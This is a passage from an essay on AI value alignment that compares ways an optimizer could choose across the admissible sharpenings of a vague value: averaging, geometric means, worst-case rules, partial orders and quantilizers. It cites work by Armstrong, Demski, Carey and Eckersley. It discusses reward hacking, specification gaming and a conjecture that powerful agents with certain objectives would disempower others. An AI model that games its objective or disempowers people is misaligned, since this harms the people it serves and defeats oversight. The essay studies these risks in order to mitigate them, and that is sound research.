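Williams's later paper *Indeterminate Oughts* contains something close to this principle. In its example, a person who has promised to bring a bower bird something blue can choose between a blue spoon and a fork on the border between blue and green. The spoon is obviously the right choice. Williams holds that both choices are permissible in the sense that neither is open to neutral criticism, but that a moral agent will take the spoon because it is the only reliable way to do what is permissible. Relying on an arbitrary judgment is a fault in the agent even if the act turns out to be fine.

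Whether this reasoning favours (6, 6) depends on what the designers are obliged to do. If they promised only to improve the person's life, (6, 6) is like the blue spoon and (9, 2) like the fork. If they are obliged to provide the best life available, neither option is determinately permissible, and the argument gives no reason to prefer (6, 6). Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the assumption that only the best option is permissible, which people can reject for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

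The principle still has some awkward results. If the only alternatives to the ordinary life are (9, 2) and (5.01, 5.01), the designers have to choose the second, which improves on the ordinary life by only 0.01 at every weight. They would give up an improvement of 1.9 under v_s to avoid a loss of 0.9 under v_t. Some people would find that too cautious.

The verdict also depends on the status quo and the range of admissible weights. If the ordinary life scored 4 on both, (9, 2) would be better at every admissible weight, and the principle would permit it even with (6, 6) available. If instead the lowest admissible weight were 0.45 rather than 0.3, (9, 2) would be worth at least 5.15 and would count as determinately good. Since the principle guards only against losses relative to the status quo, it permits choices with high regret, such as (9, 4) when (4, 10) is available.

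### Choosing for others, permanently

Alpha's decision is almost entirely about Alpha, but a powerful optimizer might choose for many people and leave no way to undo the choice. In Williams's defence, people settle an indeterminate question by making up their own minds, but the people who live with the optimizer's choice may have settled the question differently.

Suppose that 100 people each settle on a weight, and their weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. If an optimizer gives them all (9, 2), about 32 of them will be worse off than before by their own standards. If it gives them all (6, 6), none will be. If they can choose for themselves, about 32 will take (9, 2) and 68 will take (6, 6). So (9, 2) may be a good choice for someone who weights pleasure heavily but a bad one to impose on everyone.

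The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ferry that is borderline seaworthy. If W. K. Clifford was right that believing beyond the evidence is always wrong, its owner isn't free to believe that it is seaworthy. William James thought such belief is permissible when the choice is forced, momentous and between live options. Even by James's standard, an owner with a clearly seaworthy ferry in the same harbour would struggle to defend using the doubtful one, because nothing forces them to use it.

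A separate objection applies when the choice is permanent. Constantinescu sees moral vagueness as mostly harmless because it can reflect "a wholesome state of undecidedness", in which people have left a question open for debate and negotiation. People can still have that debate after designers act on one sharpening, as long as the decision can be reversed. Otherwise, the debate may no longer affect anything.

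To forbid (9, 2) even when the only alternative is the ordinary life, these objections need the stronger principle that no one should make a permanent change to other people's lives unless it is determinately an improvement. But this principle would also forbid moving people from (9, 2) to (6, 6), because that isn't an improvement at weights above 0.57. People would have to keep whichever life they started with, even if they had started with it by accident.

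Letting people decide for themselves would avoid that result in many cases. But some choices affect everyone, such as what to do with a shared planet, and some affect people who don't exist yet. In those cases, a rule that requires everyone's agreement or a determinate improvement may permit only the status quo, even when the status quo is one of several borderline options.

### Does indeterminacy make the danger worse?

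Steiner's argument that people have no true values led to a dispute about what this means for Goodhart's law. A reader commented under the first post in the sequence that arguments based on the law don't need true values to exist. The reader regards these arguments as impossibility results, which are stronger when they hold under more favourable assumptions. On this view, if optimizing a proxy is dangerous even when people have definite values, the lack of such values makes the problem worse, or at least different. Steiner replied that the hard question is how to define misalignment formally without a unique standard for judging results.

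The opposing view is that an optimizer has less to get wrong if there is no true target, because then no admissible weight is incorrect.

The reader's argument works only if the existence of true values is a favourable assumption. A proof that a method fails to hit a definite target doesn't show that it fails when there is no such target. In one way, true values make the problem easier, because an AI can gather evidence about them and improve its estimates. But they also set a single standard that every other objective fails to match, and without them several objectives may be equally acceptable.

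Which side is right depends on what counts as success when no single sharpening is the true one. If an outcome must be good under every admissible sharpening, indeterminacy makes success harder, because otherwise the outcome would only have to be good under the true one. If it must be good under at least one, indeterminacy makes success easier, because any admissible sharpening will do.

Compared with the ordinary life, (9, 2) passes the easier test and fails the harder one. If the true weight were equally likely to be anywhere in the range, (9, 2) would have a 68% chance of being an improvement. (6, 6) passes all three tests, so even the hardest one can be passed, but an optimizer that maximizes v_s does not select for lives that pass it.

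## Ways of choosing across all the sharpenings

An optimizer could score each option under every sharpening and combine the scores, instead of maximizing a single sharpening. It could also optimize less hard. The simplest way to combine scores is to average them, but a single sharpening can still decide the result. In Steiner's example, nine models rate the strange meal at 2 and the tenth rates it at 1,000, so its average is higher than that of a familiar meal that all ten models rate at 10.

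### Averaging and its scale

The usual remedy is *normalization*, such as rescaling each model's ratings so that its best meal gets a 1 and its worst a 0 before averaging. If there is also an inedible meal that all ten models rate at 0, the familiar meal averages 0.90 and the strange one 0.28, so the optimizer chooses the familiar meal.

But an option that nobody would choose can distort this scale enough to change which option wins. If we add a poisonous meal that gets −990 from nine models and 0 from the tenth, the nine models' ratings span 1,000 points. The difference between 2 and 10 then almost disappears, and the strange meal wins by 0.99 to 0.90.

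Setting the scale using only familiar cases doesn't help here, because the ten models already agree about familiar meals and still rate the strange one very differently. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives a similar example from population ethics. An objective might add total and average wellbeing, using weights that seem sensible for the world's present population. If new technology then allows a far larger population, the total could become so large that the average stops affecting the decision.

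In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) compares this problem to the winner's curse. An AI that considers many reward functions will put most of its effort into the few that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable. Armstrong thinks that normalization removes this problem but that each standard method introduces its own distortion.

Even with an agreed scale, averaging doesn't always favour a balanced outcome. Averaging v_s and v_t gives pleasure (x) and autonomy (y) a weight of 0.5 each. On the straight frontier x + y = 1, every life is then worth 0.5, so all pleasure, all autonomy and an equal mix are tied. On the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, the average is highest at (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71 whatever weight pleasure gets.

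In this example, the average of admissible weights is itself an admissible weight, so an optimizer that averages is still maximizing a single sharpening. Which one depends on how much each sharpening counts in the average. If all weights on pleasure from 0.3 to 0.7 count equally, the average is 0.5. But we could describe the same sharpenings by how many units of autonomy a unit of pleasure is worth, which ranges from 3/7 to 7/3. If all values of that ratio count equally, the average weight on pleasure is about 0.56, and the best life on the straight frontier is all pleasure. If we instead use how many units of pleasure a unit of autonomy is worth, and count all values of that ratio equally, the average weight on pleasure is about 0.44, and the best life is all autonomy.

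### Whether averaging tames Goodhart's law

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that an AI could avoid Goodhart's law by averaging over all the utility functions that might be correct, weighted by their probability. If the AI accounts for all the uncertainty properly, Armstrong wrote, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski disputes this. Demski worries that a mixture of slightly wrong functions is itself slightly wrong. The mixture may withstand more optimization than its parts, but Demski asks why it wouldn't eventually break down too.

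Demski thinks averaging gives an AI only a weak incentive to hedge against terrible results under any of the functions. A function's weight sets the rate at which the AI trades it off against the others, but doesn't reserve any resources for it. If the true function has a weight below one half, the optimum could give it the lowest possible value, because the gains on the other functions outweigh the loss.

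This happens on the straight frontier. If v_t has a weight of 0.1 in the mixture and v_s has 0.9, the average weight on pleasure is 0.66 and the optimizer chooses (1, 0), the worst life on the frontier under v_t. Raising the weight of v_t to 0.49 does not change the choice. When that weight goes just above 0.5, the optimizer switches to (0, 1), the worst life on the frontier under v_s.

Armstrong replied in a comment on the essay that the one-half threshold applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If the true function falls steeply when some important good runs out, maximizing the mixture will protect that good. With logarithmic returns on the straight frontier, the optimizer divides resources in proportion to the average weights. A weight of 0.1 on v_t gives (0.66, 0.34), and equal weights give (0.5, 0.5), without a tie or a sudden switch.

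Armstrong developed the point in *When Goodharting is optimal*, using a robot that can move between a left and a right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability that only turns spent on the left square count and a 49.9% probability that only turns spent on the right square do, so it goes left and stays there forever. Armstrong argues that this isn't a failure, though it looks like a typical one. Even someone who cared only about the right square, but didn't know in advance which square would turn out more probable, would want the robot to commit to one, because a robot that goes back and forth wastes turns moving.

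Suppose instead that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). These returns diminish very slowly, but Armstrong finds that the robot will keep returning to both squares forever, as long as it gives each a nonzero probability. For example, if the left square is nine times as probable, then after about 3,000 turns on the left, the next turn there is worth less than an early turn on the right, ignoring travel and the robot's preference for earlier rewards. Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart's law because they know their values have diminishing returns, while the objectives in their examples don't.

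The available options can also lead the robot to compromise. If a third square is worth 0.7 under the "left" function and 0.5 under the "right" one, it averages about 0.6, so the robot goes there instead of to a square that averages 0.5. But the robot will also choose a square worth 1.5 under one function and −0.1 under the other, because it averages about 0.7, even though this is worse than nothing under the second function. Armstrong says the outcome depends on whether the frontier is rounded or flat, which matches the difference between the quarter circle and the straight line.

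Armstrong and Demski disagree less than it first appears. Armstrong's claim requires that the AI considers the ideal function and gives it a probability that isn't too low, and that the functions are normalized and include any diminishing returns. Demski thinks the first condition, known as *realizability*, is unrealistic because the world is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses an AI can hold. Armstrong answers by defining the ideal function as the result of a specified process for working out a person's preferences, so that it is in the set by definition. Demski accepted that this might make a difference, and both agree that including more information about people's values reduces the problem.

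Demski also notes that the candidate functions overlap, since each is plausible only because it fits the same human judgments. That makes it harder to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. The point is stronger for sharpenings, which must agree on every clear case. But in the example, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 meet that requirement, and averaging still leads to an extreme on the straight frontier.

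### Averaging when nothing is true

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented on Armstrong's essay that the robot has no way to learn which function is correct. If it did, acting on the average would almost always be worse than finding out first. An optimizer facing a vague value can never learn which sharpening is correct, because there is no correct one.

Steiner thinks this undermines averaging altogether. If people were uncertain about which model of their values was true, they should update their probabilities and take the average. Without a true model, Steiner would rather use a rule that gives more weight to pessimistic models or penalizes disagreement between models. The strange meal then loses because it scores poorly on nine reasonable models, however high it scores on the tenth.

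This goes a little too far. People usually justify averaging by saying that the average is the best available prediction of the truth. That reason fails when there is no true value, but this doesn't show that averaging is a bad way to settle a conflict. The weights are then a choice rather than a measure of evidence, so someone who averages has to defend them on other grounds, such as treating the sharpenings equally, though the exchange-rate example shows that even equal treatment is ambiguous.

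The results also become harder to check. Demski suggests that an AI should lower its high estimates if its record shows they have usually been too high. This could correct the original optimizer's curse, though it gives little protection at extreme values the AI has rarely met. It can't correct a conflict between sharpenings, because no later observation reveals what an outcome was "really" worth.

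### Multiplying instead of adding

The geometric average of n ratings is the nth root of their product. The strange meal's geometric average is only 3.7, so the familiar meal wins with 10. The tenth model would have to rate the strange meal at nearly 20 million for it to win. The units don't matter either, because multiplying all of one model's ratings by 1,000 raises every meal's geometric average by the same factor.

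Scott Garrabrant discusses geometric averaging in a comment on Diffractor's 2023 post *infrafunctions and robust optimization*. The option with the highest geometric average is the *Nash bargaining solution*, the agreement that a standard theory of bargaining recommends, if the sharpenings are treated as parties who each receive zero when talks fail. On the straight frontier, v_s times v_t is 0.25 at the equal mix and 0.21 at either end, so geometric averaging breaks the tie in favour of the equal mix.

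However, the zero point still matters. Adding 100 to every rating in the meal example leaves each model's ranking and the differences between meals unchanged, but the strange meal's geometric average becomes 129 and the familiar meal's becomes 110, so the strange meal wins. A natural choice is to set the status quo to zero under every sharpening and consider only options that are at least as good. This protects against losses, but it gives the status quo a lot of influence over the result.

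### The worst case

Someone who wants an outcome to be good under every sharpening could score each option by its lowest value under any sharpening and pick the option with the highest score. On the straight frontier, this worst-case rule picks (0.5, 0.5), because moving towards pleasure lowers v_t and moving towards autonomy lowers v_s. It also picks the balanced life on the quarter circle. In the earlier choice between (9, 2), (2, 9) and (5.4, 5.4), an equal average favours either extreme over the compromise, by 5.5 to 5.4. The worst-case rule picks the compromise, because each extreme is worth only 4.1 under one of the sharpenings.

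This rule also needs a common scale. Suppose we subtract 1 from every value under v_t, which doesn't change how v_t compares lives. Every life on the straight frontier now has its lowest value under v_t, so the rule maximizes v_t alone and picks (0, 1). This life is worse than the status quo of (0.4, 0.4) under v_s, so the rule causes the kind of loss it was supposed to prevent.

Measuring every value from the status quo fixes most of the problem. The status quo then scores 0 under every sharpening, so the rule never picks anything worse than the status quo under any of them. The units still affect which improvement it picks. For example, doubling the gains under v_t moves the choice from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.58, 0.42), though both lives are better than the status quo under both sharpenings.

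The most pessimistic sharpening can strongly affect the worst-case choice. In the example with values x − kx³, where k lies between 0 and 0.01 and lives up to x = 20 are possible, the worst-case choice is x = 5.8. Maximizing the equal-weighted average gives x = 8.2, which is worth more under v_s but only 2.7 under v_t, compared with 3.8 for the worst-case choice. Adding one sharpening with k = 0.1 lowers the worst-case choice to 1.8. Averaging that sharpening equally with 100 others spread evenly over the original range lowers the average-based choice only from about 8.2 to 7.5.

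If it is unclear whether the new sharpening is admissible, the worst-case rule's recommendation is also unclear. Averaging can reduce this problem by giving doubtful sharpenings a low weight, whereas the worst-case rule either lets a single sharpening eliminate an option or ignores that sharpening.

In a later essay, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong objects that the worst-case rule ignores what we know about trade-offs. Suppose there are a trillion trillion variables and a disaster occurs if one particular variable becomes negative, but the AI doesn't know which one. Under the worst-case rule, the AI treats a negative value in any of them as the disaster, while under averaging it treats each negative value as having a one in a trillion trillion chance of being the disaster. Armstrong says that anyone with a good reason to be more cautious can work out how much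 the extra safety is worth and include that in the average.

The example assumes that only one variable really matters, so it is less persuasive when every sharpening is equally admissible. A person may want an outcome that is good under all of them without having misestimated any probability. Still, it seems excessive for one sharpening out of a trillion trillion to block an enormous improvement under all the others.

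A reader of Armstrong's essay defends the worst-case rule for situations with an opponent. If an enemy lays landmines where they are most likely to hit a vehicle, the driver should plan for the worst arrangement. The rule could also apply to a vague value if a hostile party picks the sharpening after the decision, as when a company and its critics each choose the definition of "feeling better" that suits them.

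### When the rule can toss a coin

Random choices complicate the worst-case rule. Choosing between (9, 2) and (2, 9) by coin toss gives an average value of 5.5 under both v_s and v_t. The compromise is worth 5.4 under both, so the coin toss looks better if the rule scores a lottery by its lowest *average* value.

An ordinary utility function never makes tossing a coin better than every definite option, because it scores a lottery by the average value of its outcomes, which can't be higher than the value of the best one. Diffractor's *infrafunctions* generalize utility functions so that a coin toss can be better. An infrafunction is a set of functions, and its score for a lottery is the lowest average value that any function in the set assigns. Diffractor proves that, under some technical conditions, these sets correspond exactly to the *concave* ways of scoring lotteries, under which a mixture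 of two lotteries scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. Ordinary averaging, geometric averaging and the worst case all belong to one family in this framework.

Once the coin has landed on (9, 2), whose lowest value is 4.1, the worst-case rule would recommend switching to the compromise. Diffractor avoids this with an updating method that also counts how well each function would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Half of v_t's score, for example, comes from (2, 9), which it values at 6.9. Keeping (9, 2) then scores 5.5 under both sharpenings, while switching to the compromise scores 6.15 under v_t but only 4.75 under v_s, so the optimizer keeps (9, 2).

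This makes the optimizer's choices consistent over time, but it may not satisfy someone who cares about the actual outcome. Whichever way the coin lands, the person ends up with a life worse than the ordinary one, worth 5, under one of the sharpenings. Under that sharpening, the lottery scores well only because of the life the person would have led if the coin had landed the other way. To guarantee a determinately good outcome, we have to take the minimum for each possible result rather than for the lottery as a whole.

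### A minimum under every sharpening

The worst-case rule selects the option whose lowest value across the sharpenings is highest. A less demanding rule allows any option that reaches a set level under every sharpening. Some option can meet this rule if and only if the level is no higher than the lowest value of the option the worst-case rule selects.

On the straight frontier, the highest level a life can reach under every sharpening is 0.5, and on the quarter circle it is 0.71. If the required level is 0.4, the value of the status quo, every life on the straight frontier with between 0.25 and 0.75 units of pleasure qualifies. People could choose among these by some other consideration, such as what the affected person prefers. But if the status quo were already (0.5, 0.5), no other life on the straight frontier would reach its level under both sharpenings, and the rule would permit no change.

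We can avoid needing common units by setting the required level as a share of the possible improvement over the status quo. Under v_t, the status quo is worth 0.4 and the best life on the straight frontier is worth 0.7. The equal mix is worth 0.5, so it achieves a third of the possible improvement, and by symmetry it does the same under v_s. No other life on this frontier achieves as large a share under both. On the quarter circle, the balanced life achieves 85% under both. A requirement of half the possible improvement under every sharpening is therefore easy to meet on the quarter circle but impossible on the straight frontier.

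Under this rule, admitting another sharpening can remove options but never add any, so admitting too many may leave none.

### Leaving some options unranked

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't use a single score, or any other objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. They could instead use a *partial order*, in which some outcomes can't be compared. The sharpenings of a vague value already give such an order, in which one outcome ranks above another if it is determinately better, meaning better on every sharpening.

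His argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics. Adding people with lives worth living, while also making everyone else happier, doesn't seem to make a population worse. It also seems that making people equal can be an improvement if it raises the worst off enough. A sequence of such steps leads from a small, very happy population to a huge one whose members have lives barely worth living. But many people judge the original population at least as good. These judgments form a cycle, so no complete ranking can fit all of them.

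A partial order can avoid contradicting any of these judgments by leaving some comparisons open. Eckersley proves that leaving one open isn't enough, because the other comparisons in the cycle form a chain that settles it. At least two judgments therefore have to be uncertain. In terms of sharpenings, no sharpening is admissible if every judgment in the cycle is settled, and if all but one are settled, every admissible sharpening violates the remaining one.

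He also considers objectives that assign probabilities to complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the n judgments in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each judgment add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With four judgments, for example, at least one has a 25% or greater chance of being violated, however the probabilities are assigned.

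It is hard to decide what to do when options aren't comparable, which happens often with the sharpenings of "a good life". On the quarter circle, the partial order excludes the lives outside the arc from (0.39, 0.92) to (0.92, 0.39), since each is worse than some other life at every admissible weight. It doesn't determine which life on the arc to choose. On the straight frontier it excludes no lives, so an optimizer that picks among them at random could still end up at an extreme.

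Eckersley lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching harder for a clearly better option, and says none is ideal. Searching harder is the most promising when there is a determinately better option to find. Doing nothing favours the status quo, which may be a borderline choice too. Asking a human can't reveal which option is better if there is no fact about which is better, but it can give the decision to someone with more right to make it.

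An AI could compare options by the probability or share of sharpenings on which each is best, then choose the leading option if its margin is large enough and ask otherwise. In the earlier example, (6, 6) is best at 68% of the admissible weights and (9, 2) at 32%. An AI that requires a lead of 30 percentage points would choose (6, 6), and one that requires 50 would ask. Like the rule for degrees of truth, this rule counts the sharpenings that favour an option but ignores how much better the option is on each.

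Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful agent with a fully certain, open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower others, while an uncertain one would do this only to agents that threatened many different objectives. A partial order alone wouldn't rule out disempowerment that was an improvement under every sharpening on the list.

### Sampling from a trusted distribution

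All of these rules still search for the best or least objectionable option. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system that searches less hard, called a *quantilizer* (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). Its designers start with a distribution of actions they trust, such as those a human might take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10% when q = 0.1.

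D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer gives actions outside the top fraction a probability of zero. Those inside it have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them sum to 1. (If an action lies on the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) Q(a) is therefore at most 1/q times D(a) for every action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses this fact to derive Taylor's guarantee.

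Let c(a) be some cost of action a that is never negative. Then

average cost under Q = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × average cost under D

The expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

The proof doesn't depend on which cost we choose. For any sharpening v_t, let the cost be how far an action's result falls below the status quo under v_t, or zero if it doesn't. The expected cost is then at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This protection, which none of the earlier rules offers, holds for every sharpening at once, including those that nobody has written down, and doesn't require a common scale.

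Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and exactly one of them causes a loss of 10 under v_t. The expected loss from the trusted distribution is 0.01. If the harmful action is the best under v_s, an ordinary optimizer chooses it and causes a loss of 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the ten best actions, so it has a 10% chance of choosing the harmful one and an expected loss of 1, exactly the limit.

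This guarantee can mean missing much better options. Suppose the trusted distribution covers only familiar lives, spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, and the sharpenings are x and x − 0.01x³. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks a life between 0.9 and 1, where the two sharpenings differ by less than 0.01 on average. It never picks x = 20, which was worth −60 under v_t, but it also never picks x = 5.8, which is much better than any familiar life under both sharpenings. Its average choice of 0.95 is slightly worse than the status quo of x = 1.

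Regret is also never negative, so the bound applies to it, but the bound is rarely useful for regret. If actions from the trusted distribution have an average regret of 3, then with q = 0.1 the bound is 30, which may be more than the regret of any available action.

The cost in this bound has to count losses without subtracting gains. Suppose half of the trusted actions are worth 1 more than the status quo under v_t and the other half 1 less, averaging zero. If v_s ranks all the harmful ones first, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those and loses 1 on average. This is within the bound, because the trusted distribution's expected loss, ignoring gains, was 0.5, and the bound allows up to 1/q = 2 times that. The bound therefore doesn't protect someone who trusted the distribution because it did no net harm.

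Carey applies this to an objective that leaves out part of what the designers want. If the missing part can make an action much worse but can improve it only up to a limit, quantilizing gives the best possible guarantee. If it can improve an action without limit but worsen it only up to a limit, either maximizing the objective or imitating the trusted distribution gives a better guarantee. If it can do unlimited good or harm, only pure imitation has any guarantee. In the LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization*, Carey considers the unlimited case more realistic for fully general, autonomous tasks, because their effects can be so far-reaching.

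In three simple simulated tasks, Carey's quantilizers achieved more of the true reward than systems trained to maximize a proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitating human players in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of human examples, so they only approximated the quantilizer in the proof.

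MIRI also says that a quantilizer depends heavily on the trusted distribution and does badly when it has to act repeatedly. With q = 0.1, three decisions in a row can make a harmful sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Designers could apply the quantilizer once to whole plans, but they would then need a trusted distribution over plans.

Quantilizing is also closely linked to the worst-case rule. Diffractor describes an agent that knows only that its objective differs from the true one by a small amount on average over actions from the trusted distribution, so the difference could be enormous for rare actions. Taylor and others had already shown that the best worst-case response is to quantilize. This setup fits sharpenings that agree about familiar lives and may disagree about anything else, and it doesn't require a list of the sharpenings.

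Recent work supports limiting optimization but leaves open how much is safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical result that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying the proxy. If the agent stays close enough to policies it could have chosen without the proxy, the proxy can still improve on present performance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents theorems on the inevitability of reward hacking when selecting among a language model's answers, and on the threshold at which it begins.

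*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests, on mathematics and reasoning problems, a method that lowers an answer's score when the answer is unlike those the model typically writes, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. The method works if the penalty is large wherever the reward model scores answers too highly and small for good answers. But it still selects a single answer, so it doesn't have the quantilizer's guarantee. As Carey points out, a system that maximizes a mixture of reward and typicality can settle on one action with unlimited hidden harm. Mathematics problems also have correct answers, unlike a choice between sharpenings.

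### Where the curse returns

Any combined score is a function that an optimizer can push to an extreme. If the combination omits a sharpening, the combined score takes the place of v_s and the omitted sharpening takes the place of v_t. The worst-case rule doesn't protect against this. If the list for the straight frontier contains only weights of 0.6 and 0.7 on pleasure, the life with the highest minimum score is (1, 0), at 0.6. Under an omitted weight of 0.3, that life scores only 0.3. The balanced outcome depends on including at least one weight below 0.5.

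Leaving out an entire good is worse than getting the weights slightly wrong, which does little harm when the function already includes steep penalties for losing what is essential. Neth warns that even a system that does well on a whole set of proxies can neglect features that none of them measures. Armstrong agrees that Goodhart's law will always be a problem when the objective omits important variables, however cautiously the AI combines those it has. Armstrong adds that putting a variable in the wrong category, such as treating something essential as merely nice to have, can be as bad as omitting it.

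The original optimizer's curse also occurs if the optimizer has to estimate the scores. Suppose ten options are all truly worth zero under each of ten sharpenings, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. With one sharpening, the winner's estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. Averaging the ten estimates for each option reduces this to about 0.49, because independent errors partly cancel. The worst-case rule reverses the bias. The lowest of ten estimates is usually well below zero, so even the winning option's score is about 0.7 too low on average.

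This protection disappears if the estimates share their errors. If all ten sharpenings rely on the same mistaken prediction about an option, the average and the minimum are both wrong by the same amount, and the winner is again overestimated by 1.54. Combining reward models failed in a similar way when all of them favoured lists. A combined score is also as vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors as any other estimate. Maier and colleagues note that such errors can make further optimization useless or harmful.

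But each sharpening is exact, so every option has a true value under it. Smith and Winkler's method can therefore correct for estimation error by shrinking the estimates towards sensible prior values before the optimizer combines them. The disagreement that remains between sharpenings comes from vagueness, and no amount of evidence will remove it.
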